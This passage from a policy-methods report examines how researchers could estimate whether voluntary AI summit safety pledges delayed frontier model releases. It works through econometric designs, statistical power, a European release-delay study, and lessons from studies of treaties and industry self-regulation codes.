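Difference in differences also assumes that the pledge changed nothing before companies made it, which is doubtful here. Three companies agreed in June 2023 to give British researchers early access to models, and seven published safety policies days before the Bletchley summit. If they did so because a summit was coming, it had already affected some of the releases counted as "before". Companies could also have hurried models out before new rules applied.

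Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, gives a formula that corrects for both problems. Adapted to release gaps, it is:

True effect = estimated effect + *a* − *d*

Here *a* is how many days the coming pledge had already added to signatories' gaps before they signed. The other correction, *d*, is how much signatories' gaps would have changed without the pledge, minus how much non-signatories' gaps changed. In the example where signatories' gaps would have fallen by 15 days and others' fell by 25, *d* is −15 − (−25) = 10. If early preparation had also lengthened signatories' gaps by 8 days, the true effect is 5 + 8 − 10 = 3 days. If signatories had instead hurried and shortened their gaps by 8 days, the true effect is 5 − 8 − 10 = −13 days.

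Nobody knows *a* or *d*. Fenaroli shows that data from before a policy cannot separate them, because early action and diverging trends produce the same pattern. The data are compatible with any effect unless the researcher can defend a limit on both *a* and *d*.

She finds more evidence to work with when a policy has a clear interval between its announcement and its start. One of her examples is an American prescription drug insurance programme, announced two years before it began, which gave eligible people a reason to delay buying medicines. The Seoul pledge had no such interval. The closest equivalent was the nine months companies had to publish their frameworks, but their promise to assess models before deployment applied from the day they signed.

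Four of the twenty signatories joined after Seoul. Roth and colleagues show that a standard analysis can give badly wrong estimates when signing dates differ, because it uses companies that have already signed as a comparison for those signing later. If the pledge affects companies differently, the overall estimate can even have the opposite sign from the effect on every company. Comparing new signatories only with companies that have not yet signed avoids this problem, but few such companies are at the frontier.

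### Rivals who react

A comparison group is useful only if the pledge does not affect it. AI developers watch one another's launches closely, so a delay at one company may change another's plans. Suppose a pledge delays a signatory's model by 14 days. If a non-signatory takes the opportunity to launch 6 days sooner, difference in differences estimates the delay at 20 days instead of 14. If the non-signatory feels less pressure and launches 6 days later, the estimate is 8 days.

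Companies can also write such reactions into their safety rules. In its review of 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) said its researchers had concerns about approaches that let companies weaken safeguards because a competitor has released a model. Under such a rule, one company's launch could directly shorten another's release gap.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

The most capable developers that didn't sign the Seoul pledge are mostly Chinese, and many of them made a similar promise seven months later. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that DeepSeek and sixteen other companies signed China's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. By his count, sixteen of the seventeen had not made such promises before. The other is presumably Zhipu, then the only Chinese company to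 have signed in Seoul.

Like the Seoul signatories, these companies promised to red-team their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures for safety. Some of the language is identical, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese version may have carried more weight than a purely voluntary pledge, because the think tank that announced it belongs to China's industry ministry.

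Comparing signatories with Chinese companies from 2025 onwards therefore means comparing companies under two different pledges. If the Seoul pledge and the Chinese commitments each delayed models by 10 days, difference in differences would show no effect from either. A researcher could use only releases between May and December 2024, but few frontier models came out in those months, and many of them must have been well into development before the Seoul summit.

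The Chinese commitments lack the thresholds at the centre of the Seoul pledge, and go further on data security and open-source models. The effect of thresholds would be hard to isolate by comparing the two groups of companies, because Chinese companies also have to pass a security assessment before releasing certain models, have different customers and often publish their models' weights.

### A weighted mix of non-signatories

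A researcher could combine non-signatories into a closer match for one signatory instead of comparing averages. *Synthetic Control* (2026) describes this method as a weighted average of untreated units that resembles the treated one. The non-signatories available for comparison form the donor pool. Their weights can't be negative and must add up to one, which keeps the weighted average within the range of real companies.

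Suppose a signatory had an average release gap of 60 days before its pledge, and two non-signatories had gaps of 90 and 40 days. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 reproduce the signatory's figure:

0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60 days

After the pledge, the two non-signatories' gaps fall to 50 and 25 days. The same weights then give the estimated gap without a pledge:

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 25 = 35 days

If the signatory's actual gap is 40 days, the estimated effect is again +5 days. This assumes that a mix that matched the signatory in the past would have kept matching it without the pledge.

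Leading AI companies may have no good match. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese non-signatory Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, at 151.6 on its capabilities index, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, at 158.2. A weighted average cannot exceed its highest component, so if every donor scores below 158.2, no mix of them can match OpenAI on capability. The same applies to release gaps if signatories waited longer between releases than everyone else before they signed.

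Several studies of the method treat this as a serious weakness. *The Synthetic Control Method with Nonlinear Outcomes* (2023) notes that a good match is less likely when the treated unit is extreme or the sample is small, and repeats earlier advice to use the method only when the match is close. *On the Assumptions of Synthetic Control Methods* (2021) reports simulations in which estimates worsened as the donors differed more from the target.

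Donors that react to the pledge or make a similar one cause further bias. *A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference* (2024) offers a correction for cases where a few donors are strongly affected and the rest only weakly. That condition may not hold here, because most leading Chinese companies made a similar promise in the same month. Dropping every doubtful donor can also make the match worse, as *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) illustrates. DeepSeek would pose this dilemma because it was among the non-signatories closest to the frontier in early 2025 but had also signed the Chinese commitments.

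### A model of waiting times

The methods so far use average release gaps, so they leave out models that never came out. These may include the models that a pledge affected most. A waiting-time model can include them, because it uses the fact that a model has waited at least 90 days even if nobody knows when the wait will end. A common version is:

h(t) = h0(t) exp(bP + cX)

The symbols have these meanings:

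- **t** is the number of days since the model's ready date.
- **h(t)** is the hazard, roughly the chance that a model still unreleased after *t* days comes out on the next day.
- **h0(t)** is the baseline hazard, which applies when P and X are both zero.
- **exp** is the exponential function, which raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power in brackets.
- **P** is 1 if the company had made the pledge and 0 if it had not.
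- **b** measures how strongly the pledge changes the hazard.
- **X** is another influence on the launch, for example 1 if a rival has released a model in the past two weeks and 0 otherwise. A real study would include several.
- **c** measures how strongly X changes the hazard.

The hazard ratio is exp(*b*). A ratio of 0.8, which corresponds to a *b* of about −0.22, means that on any given day a pledged model is 20 per cent less likely to be released than an otherwise similar unpledged one. If the hazard is the same every day, the average wait is one divided by the hazard. An average wait of 40 days implies a daily hazard of 1/40, or 0.025. Multiplying this by 0.8 gives a hazard of 0.02 and an average wait of 1/0.02, or 50 days, so the pledge adds 10 days.

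A constant hazard is unlikely, since a company under pressure to launch probably becomes more likely to launch the longer it waits. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to the days waited, the same ratio raises the mean from 40 days to about 45, so the ratio alone doesn't give the delay in days.

The model also assumes that the pledge reduces the hazard by the same proportion throughout the wait. A pledge to wait for outside tests would not fit this assumption. If UK AISI needed 14 days and the company launched as soon as the tests ended, the hazard would be zero for two weeks and then very high. A single ratio would average the two periods and be inaccurate for both.

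Outsiders are least likely to know when a model was ready if the company never released it, and they may not even know the model exists. A company may also have abandoned a model because it was too expensive to run. Counting that as a long safety delay would exaggerate the effect of the pledge.

### What counts as one release

Any of these methods can also give a misleading result if a company splits or renames a release. On 5 April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, but only previewed a larger one, Behemoth, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). The wait for Llama 4 ended that day if the three models count as one release, but if they count separately, the wait for Behemoth continued. The same problem arises when a company releases a weaker version publicly and offers only a limited preview of the full model.

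Limited and staged releases predate the summits. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that companies had increasingly closed or limited access to language models since OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. A researcher therefore needs to decide what counts as a release before looking at the dates. One possible rule is to include a model only if it beats the company's previous best by a fixed margin on a public index. A model's name or version number would then not affect whether it counts.

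### Prediction markets

The fifth method uses prediction markets and needs no ready date. On these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as the release of a certain model by 30 June. If a contract that pays one dollar costs 70 cents, traders as a group put the probability at roughly 70 per cent. Contracts for several dates together imply an expected release date, and a change in that date when a company announces a pledge would reflect the delay traders expect.

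Suppose the expected release date moves from 1 June to 4 June within an hour of the announcement. If traders had not expected the company to sign, they think the pledge will delay the release by 3 days. But if they had given it a 75 per cent chance of signing, prices already included three-quarters of the effect. The 3-day move is the remaining quarter, so the full expected delay is 12 days.

The method assumes that the pledge was the only relevant news in that hour and that enough people were trading for prices to be informative. The first assumption is doubtful for summits, because governments and companies often make several announcements on the same day. Contracts may also count a limited preview as a release. Traders can bet only on models they have heard of, but a pledge may matter most for models still years away. Even if the pledge alone moved prices, the change would measure what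 traders believed about the pledge, which could be wrong.

### How large an effect a study could detect

Even with perfect data and no bias, there may be too few frontier models to detect a realistic delay. Suppose a researcher has the release gaps for 24 models from before a summit and 24 from after it, with six companies each releasing four models in each period. Suppose the standard deviation of the gaps, which measures their spread around the average, is 45 days.

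Researchers usually choose a test that would report an effect by mistake in only 5 per cent of studies where none exists. They also want 80 per cent power, meaning that the test would detect a real effect of a given size in four studies out of five. For a simple before-and-after comparison, the smallest change that meets both standards is:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 45 × √(1/24 + 1/24) ≈ 36 days

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent test and the 0.84 to the 80 per cent power.

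This treats the 48 releases as independent, but models from one company share managers, computing capacity and launch habits. If the gaps for one company's models in one period have a correlation of 0.3, the detectable change grows by a factor of:

√(1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 1.38

That raises it to about 50 days. The table below adds some other cases with the same standard deviation.

| Design | Smallest reliably detectable change |
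|---|---|
| Before and after, 24 releases in each period, all independent | 36 days |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.3 within each company and period | 50 days |
| Difference in differences with an equally large comparison group, all independent | 51 days |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.3 | 71 days |
| Before and after, six companies with unlimited releases and a correlation of 0.3 | 40 days |

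An effect must be larger for difference in differences to detect it, because the changes in both groups vary randomly. The last row shows that waiting for more launches helps only a little if the same six companies make them all. These figures may be optimistic, since Roth and colleagues warn that standard methods can perform poorly when only a few groups have received a treatment.

With 24 independent releases before the summit and 24 after it, a two-week delay would therefore be detected in only about one study in five, so finding no significant change would be weak evidence that the pledge had no effect. An estimate must also exceed about 25 days to be statistically significant, so a study that did detect a true two-week delay would greatly exaggerate it. Detecting a delay of that length reliably would take about 162 independent releases in each period.

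### Comparing one model across countries

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the closest thing to a large study of delayed releases, covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares places, which avoids the problem of determining when each model was ready for release. Figueiredo (2026) reported the study's findings on 29 June in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

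The researchers recorded whether each model reached the EU and the United Kingdom later than the United States, or not at all. Since it is the same model in each place, its ready date cancels out:

(EU release − ready date) − (US release − ready date) = EU release − US release

The company's general level of caution, the model's capabilities and most of the safety work also cancel out, leaving only differences between the places, such as laws, languages and the capacity to serve local customers.

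Companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the United Kingdom, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the United Kingdom. These delays became less common over time. The researchers found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, although companies restricted several other models to selected organisations. People in the United Kingdom never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index. People in the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked highest, but developers there got access at the same time as Americans. Because those developers were paying customers, the model's European release was not late.

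GovAI's researchers then used public sources to judge the main reason for each of 68 delays or non-releases. That total seems to count the EU and the United Kingdom separately, because 11 per cent of 375 (about 41) plus 7 per cent of 375 (about 26) is close to 68. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law, and nine to other causes such as limited computing capacity, language support or an unfinished product. They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but its rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data and were not yet enforceable.

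Comparing the EU with the United Kingdom is particularly informative because their data protection laws are similar. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reported that Meta planned to release multimodal models, which handle images and other media, in the United Kingdom but not in the EU. GovAI's researchers think most such differences result from stricter enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there on how the law applies to language models.

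The dates in this study are stronger evidence than the causes it gives for delays. A company may blame a regulator for a delay it would have had anyway, and public statements seldom reveal what else was unfinished. The study covers only four companies and has not had formal peer review. Some coverage also overstated its findings. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) opens by linking the whole 11 per cent to data protection rules, although that figure includes delays from every cause.

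A report by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies for the EU, provides a partial check. According to William Fry's *DPC AI Report Part 1* (2026), the regulator discussed about 180 AI products with companies between 2021 and 2025, usually before launch. It recorded nine launches that were delayed or cancelled after it intervened, while 95 per cent of the products went ahead without delay caused by its review.

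The two counts, nine and 56, measure different things. GovAI's researchers included British cases and cases in which a company may have kept a model out of Europe without consulting the Irish regulator. The regulator counted only delays that followed its own intervention, but it included products other than language models. It has some reason to understate the burden of its reviews, and companies have some reason to overstate it.

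GovAI's method cannot measure the effect of a summit pledge. Because the pledge applies to a company's models everywhere, subtracting one region's release date from another's removes the pledge's effect along with the ready date. Suppose a company would have released a model in the United States on 1 June and in the EU on 11 August, 71 days later. If a pledge delays both launches by 14 days, they move to 15 June and 25 August, which are still 71 days apart.

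### New Delhi as a placebo test

The New Delhi pledges could serve as a placebo test for an estimation method, because they concern usage statistics and multilingual evaluation and set no conditions for release. A sound method should find that they had almost no effect on release gaps. If it finds a large effect, it is probably picking up something else, such as product cycles or companies timing launches for summit publicity.

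A researcher would run the test by first fixing the definition of a release, the comparison group and the number of months on each side of the summit, and then using the same choices for Seoul and New Delhi. Suppose the estimated effect is +20 days for Seoul and +18 for New Delhi. If the same bias affected both estimates, only 2 of Seoul's 20 days would be due to the pledge. An estimate near zero for New Delhi would make the Seoul result more credible, but not by much if the study could detect only effects of 36 days or more.

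New Delhi is an imperfect placebo because a company might delay a model slightly to finish its multilingual tests. Other events around the summit could also have affected release dates. Anthropic loosened its framework in the month of the summit, and in June the American government arranged for voluntary early access to new models. That month the government also barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and the company suspended both for everyone a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions in less than three weeks. A study that counted the return of those models as new releases would record delays unrelated to any pledge.

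Besides New Delhi, a researcher could test many dates on which no summit took place. If 60 of 200 randomly chosen dates showed an apparent effect at least as large as Seoul's, an effect that size could easily have arisen without any pledge.

### What companies would need to disclose

Better statistical methods cannot replace dates that companies keep private. A convincing study would need the following records for every frontier model, including those that launched on time:

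- The day on which the main training run ended, and the day on which the company finished the version it eventually released.
- The planned launch date as it stood at fixed points, such as 90, 60 and 30 days before release, with the reason for each change.
- The start and end dates of internal and outside safety tests, and of any repairs that followed.
- The dates on which the company finished its other preparations, such as pricing, computing capacity and customer support.
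- The first day of internal deployment, of any limited preview and of release, listed separately for each country and version.
- The rule that required any postponement, and whether the company had adopted it before making a summit pledge.
- A permanent identifier for each model, so that outsiders can follow one that the company splits, renames or shelves.

The fourth item is needed because safety tests that run alongside other preparations may cause no delay.

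Some of this information would be useful for other reasons. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) argues that outside testers could prepare better if they knew when training would end, and that governments could use the notice to get ready for a release. Companies may reasonably object to telling competitors their launch plans, but they could give the records in confidence to a regulator or auditor, who would publish totals after the models came out. The Irish regulator's count of delayed launches shows that a public body can report such totals across many products, although the count reflects the regulator's own judgement of what caused each delay.

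A legal duty to disclose would not guarantee complete records. EU law requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data that includes the date they placed the model on the EU market. On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries and estimated that 20 models still lacked one. The published summaries show when a model came out but not when it was ready.

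Even a full history of planned launch dates might not reveal a delay caused by a pledge, because the company may have built the extra time into its schedule. Suppose a company used to allow 28 days for safety work and, because of a pledge, now allows 42. If it launches on schedule, its records will contain no postponement, although the pledge added two weeks. Researchers would need to know how the company drew up its schedule, and preferably have schedules from before it signed.

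## What studies of treaties and industry codes found

Governments and companies made voluntary promises long before the AI summits. For some of those promises, researchers had yearly records of what signatories and non-signatories did, which nobody has for AI releases. They used these records to ask whether a promise constrains signatories, meaning that signing changes what they do, or only screens them, meaning that signing shows who was already willing. The most detailed debate is about an international monetary treaty. The American pollution programmes that researchers studied are more like the summit pledges, because companies joined them voluntarily.

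### High compliance and easy promises

By the early 1990s, several scholars of international relations and law had concluded that states usually keep their agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. They tended to blame lapses on unclear wording, limited capacity or events beyond a state's control. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) challenged this reading in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was high, but argued that states might be promising little more than they would have done anyway.

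To illustrate the mistake, they imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears few wrong notes in either, and decides that rehearsals don't matter. She has not checked whether the orchestras in her district switched to easier music. States also choose which commitments to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

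Downs and colleagues look at the depth of an agreement, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their theoretical model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to lower them, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again. A 5 per cent cut holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement as cuts deepen.

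The evidence comes from a survey of cases, so it provides no overall estimate. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, allowed the two sides to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the emissions cuts associated with the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, came before ratification.

Treaties from the end of the Cold War fit this argument less well, because they cut missiles and conventional forces deeply without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues discount them because the Soviet system that would have kept those weapons no longer existed. They also concede that their measure of a treaty's depth is crude, since it estimates what states would have done without the treaty from conditions at signing or from the recent trend. Their argument shows that a high compliance rate is poor evidence that a treaty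 had an effect, but not that most treaties had none.

### Whether an IMF commitment changed what governments did

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, tried to measure the effect of accepting Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty. Members that accept it may not restrict payments for imports, interest and other current transactions. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent. The IMF rarely punishes violations, so Simmons argued that the real penalty comes from investors and traders, who prefer governments with a reputation for keeping their word.

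Simmons compared 133 countries, using about 3,100 yearly observations from 1967 to 1997. Before any adjustment, countries restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed if they had accepted Article VIII and in 76 per cent if they had not. Simmons then adjusted for growth, trade shocks, the balance of payments and the time since a country's last restriction. For otherwise similar countries, the estimated probability of restrictions was 69 per cent with the commitment and 87 per cent without it, a difference of 18 percentage points. The effect peaked at about 27 points two years after a country's last restriction and had almost vanished by the sixth year. Simmons concluded that the commitment mattered most while a new policy was still fragile.

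Her model could control only for differences she had measured. In a footnote, she acknowledged that she had not corrected for countries choosing whether to commit.

An invented example shows how much that can matter. Suppose 50 governments are determined to keep payments open and 50 are reluctant. The determined ones restrict payments in 20 per cent of years and the reluctant ones in 80 per cent, whether or not they sign. If 40 determined and 10 reluctant governments sign, the averages are:

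Signatories = (40 × 20% + 10 × 80%) / 50 = 32%

Non-signatories = (10 × 20% + 40 × 80%) / 50 = 68%

Signatories look 36 points better even though signing has no effect on anyone. Comparing determined governments only with one another would remove this error, but economic statistics don't measure determination.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data with a method that treats the decision to sign as a clue to such hidden differences. It works in four steps:

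1. Use measured conditions to predict which countries will sign. A country that signs when the prediction says it won't probably has some unmeasured reason, such as a strong belief in open markets.
2. Predict restrictions in the same way, separately for signatories and non-signatories, and note where a country is more open than its circumstances suggest.
3. Estimate whether the two surprises go together. If unexpectedly willing signatories are also unexpectedly open, an ordinary comparison gives the treaty credit for their hidden motives.
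4. Take an average non-signatory and predict its behaviour with and without a signature, holding the hidden motives constant. The difference is the estimated effect of signing.

Among signatories, countries that were more willing to sign than predicted also tended to be less likely to have restrictions than predicted (correlation −0.53). With a correction for this link, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in a country's first year without them and had almost no effect after that.

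The timing also suggested screening. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signing. The IMF usually urged governments to lift their restrictions before they signed. On von Stein's reading, the treaty sent investors a useful signal because reluctant governments found it too burdensome to qualify.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. If breaking a treaty has serious consequences, governments that expect to break it will not sign, so a treaty that constrains should also screen. Governments may also have lifted restrictions early because they planned to sign, in which case the treaty caused some of the improvement before signing. Von Stein had anticipated this objection. She pointed out that restrictions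 became more common again after the year of signing, which is hard to explain if governments were protecting their reputations, and that eventual signatories had differed from other countries long before they signed.

The reply also found technical faults in von Stein's method, which assumes that the hidden motives follow a particular bell-shaped pattern that nobody can observe. The method also includes a variable marking the years after a country signed, and that variable predicts signing perfectly. The reply argued that under those conditions the model has no valid estimates, even if the software produces numbers.

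In their most telling test, they ran von Stein's model without the selection correction. The estimated effect rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points for countries one year past their last restriction, and from 1.2 to 2.3 points for those two years past it. Even without the correction, then, the effect nearly vanished in the second year. Most of the disagreement with Simmons came from other choices, especially how each model accounted for the time since a country's last restriction.

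Simmons and Hopkins then matched countries that signed with similar ones that did not. They required each pair to have the same record of restrictions over the previous four years, and also matched on signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, though the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1. Matching can't control for motives that don't show up in the data. Roughly a third of the 66 signatories also had no good match, so the estimate applies only to the rest.

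| Comparison | How much less likely signatories were to restrict payments |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 50 points |
| Simmons | 18 points overall, 27 at the peak |
| von Stein | 13 points in the first year without restrictions, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | 18 points in the year of signing, 24 in the year after |

The rows measure slightly different things, but every adjusted estimate is at most a little over half the raw gap. Even so, von Stein's claim that the commitment had little power to constrain seems too strong for the first year. On the lowest estimates in the exchange, a country one year past its last restriction had a 24 per cent chance of returning to restrictions if it had not signed and an 11 per cent chance if it had. By these estimates, signing roughly halved the risk, even if most of the difference between signatories and other countries existed already.

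### An industry code without penalties

Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme of the American chemical industry, is closer to a summit pledge than Article VIII, which is binding international law. The industry's trade association started it in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster in India, to repair the public's poor opinion of chemical companies. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations adopt such codes in industries that the public regards as dangerous or untrustworthy. An industry with a code may therefore start with a worse record than one without.

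*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the programme to test two predictions. Supporters of self-regulation expected members to improve because they would copy one another and come to share standards. Critics expected some members to benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work, since it had no explicit penalties. The findings favoured the critics. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism could overcome the pressure to conform even in a powerful association, and that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

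In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) later separated the problem into three parts. Adverse selection occurs when poor performers join because they have the most to gain from a better image. Moral hazard occurs when members make less effort after joining because outsiders can't see what they do. Free riding occurs when a company benefits from the industry's improved reputation while others pay for it.

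Adverse selection, in which companies with bad reputations are more likely to sign, is the reverse of the selection effect that critics suspect in the AI pledges. When this happens, a simple comparison of signers with non-signers can hide a real improvement.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Lenox agreed that the industry was becoming cleaner, but attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Someone comparing the industry before and after the programme would have credited the programme with that progress.

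In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later described what the more successful programmes had in common. They relied on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, often used third parties to check compliance, and gave members a forum for changing the rules as problems emerged. King was comparing programmes, so the findings don't isolate the effect of outside checks at Responsible Care.

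### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the United States Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to join a voluntary programme to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. Resources' *How well do voluntary environmental programs really work?* notes that the agency measured these cuts from 1988, so reductions made in the three years before the programme began counted towards its target. The same article attributes some of the reductions to binding rules under the Montreal Protocol, which is in some tension with the claim by Downs and colleagues that the protocol required little.

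Researchers disagree about whether participation made a difference. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that a 1999 study by Khanna and Damon found significant reductions, but that the effect disappeared in a later analysis that accounted for changes over time.

That analysis, *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007), covered manufacturing companies in 19 industry groups that the agency had invited to take part. The programme may have attracted some of the heaviest polluters, but the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 followed a trend independent of the programme. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) examined individual facilities and again found little evidence of an effect.

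Madhu Khanna, who worked on the 1999 study, also co-wrote an analysis of individual facilities from 1988 to 1995. Participating facilities cut their releases significantly faster than others, although the effect was weaker in some versions of the analysis. Company-level studies can blur this difference because one company may own both participating and non-participating facilities. The evidence on 33/50 is mixed, and the results depend on whether researchers compare companies or facilities and how they separate the effect of participation from the trend.

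The programme may also have affected how companies dealt with pollution. William McGuire found that while it ran, participants did more to prevent waste and more to recycle or treat it. After it ended, only the increase in recycling and treatment persisted, and companies shifted from recycling towards treatment. He suggests that judging participants by results alone may lead them to meet targets in less desirable ways.

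### When voluntary promises had an effect

Promises seem to work better when outsiders can tell exactly what they require. Downs and colleagues describe two attempts to stop oil tankers polluting the sea. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit. From 1978, new rules required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks so that it would not mix with oil. The tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. Inspectors can check for the tanks in port, but there may be nobody to see a discharge far out at sea.

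The tanker rules also had stronger penalties. A port could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000. Scholars who doubted the value of punishment had credited transparency for the rules' success. Downs and colleagues replied that the threat of detention was also critical. Transparency and penalties changed at the same time, so this case cannot show how well either would have worked alone.

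Similarly, Article VIII set a clear standard, the IMF consulted governments and published data on their restrictions, and investors could take their business elsewhere.

A credible threat of regulation can also motivate companies, but its effect is difficult to measure. If a government threatens to regulate a whole industry, companies outside a voluntary programme have the same reason to improve as those inside it. If both groups cut pollution by a hypothetical 30 per cent to avoid a new law, comparing them would suggest that the programme achieved nothing, even though the threat behind it worked. Innes and Sam mention that a company may also reduce pollution partly because it expects fewer enforcement actions in return. That incentive exists only where a regulator already has enforcement powers.

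Free riders are a problem even when most members are sincere, since nobody wants to bear burdens that others avoid. A programme can penalise free riders or keep them out. Downs and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of committed members might agree on stricter rules and enforce them, but they don't know whether that would be worth losing the other members.

The Seoul pledge meets few of these conditions. Its clearest duty was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, and the evidence of an effect is strongest for that duty. The promise not to deploy a dangerous model is much less precise, and neither promise carries mandatory outside checks or penalties. In a later review of treaty research, Simmons lists escape clauses among the details that can affect whether states comply, and the Seoul clause on changing approaches can serve as one. The threat of regulation has varied by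 place and time. Seoul also did little to screen its signatories. The IMF generally expected governments to remove their restrictions before they signed, whereas companies could sign in Seoul without having written a framework.

This comparison gives reason to expect that the pledge had a modest effect on releases, but it can't be used to estimate that effect in days. States and chemical plants differ from AI companies, and cutting a pollutant differs from delaying a product. Pollution studies also have far more data, since hundreds of plants report their emissions every year, while a leading AI company may release only a handful of frontier models in that time. Even with about 3,100 observations of a yes-or-no outcome, studies of Article VIII reached different conclusions about whether its effect lasted beyond the first year.

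## Why particular releases were delayed, limited or withdrawn

There are so few frontier launches that a researcher can often learn more by studying single decisions than by averaging across launches. In process tracing, the researcher reconstructs one decision from dated documents and asks what evidence each possible cause should have left. The method suits 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI held back, restricted or withdrew several models that year and explained most of these decisions in public. These decisions appear to fit the checks view, but whether they support it depends on why the companies made them.

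### How to trace one decision

Political scientists use the term "hoop test" for a condition that an explanation must meet to remain plausible. The Seoul pledge, for example, can explain a delay only if the company had signed it, or at least expected to, before deciding to delay. The pledge could not explain a postponement in January 2024, because no one had proposed it by then. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the pledge caused a delay, because a signatory can postpone a model for many other reasons.

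Other evidence, known as a smoking gun, is so unlikely under any rival explanation that finding it nearly proves a summit commitment changed a release date. An example would be an internal memo, dated before the decision, in which managers postpone a launch from 1 June to 15 June because the Seoul pledge requires a risk assessment they had not otherwise planned. The absence of such a memo proves little, because companies rarely publish internal correspondence.

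Most real evidence is weaker than a smoking gun, and Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh it. Suppose a researcher starts with a 20 per cent probability that the pledge was necessary to a delay, meaning that the delay would not have happened without it. The company then cites its own safety framework as the reason. Suppose the probability that it would do so is 0.9 if the pledge was necessary and 0.6 if it was not, since a company can have a framework without any pledge. The updated probability is:

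(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27 per cent

Citing a framework therefore raises the probability that the pledge was necessary by only 7 points, because companies would often cite one anyway. The memo would be much stronger evidence. If a researcher had a 10 per cent chance of finding such a memo when the pledge was necessary and a 0.1 per cent chance when it was not, finding one would raise the probability from 27 to 97 per cent. Searching and finding none would lower it only to 25 per cent.

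The starting figure should depend on the company. A later delay is less closely tied to the pledge if the company's framework dates from 2023, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do, than if it first appeared between Seoul and the Paris deadline, as Meta's and Amazon's did. If the starting probability for such a company is 50 per cent, the same evidence raises it to 60 per cent. All these probabilities are invented, and the cases below don't give enough information to measure the real ones.

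The same five questions apply to each case:

- When had the company planned to release the model?
- When did it release the model, if at all?
- What reason did it give for the change?
- Which document or authority did it invoke?
- Does the chain of causes lead back to a summit?

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but gave access only to a consortium of technology companies called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Anthropic said it limited access because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The consortium was meant to use it to strengthen existing code. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it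 was not selling, and announced no plans for a commercial release.

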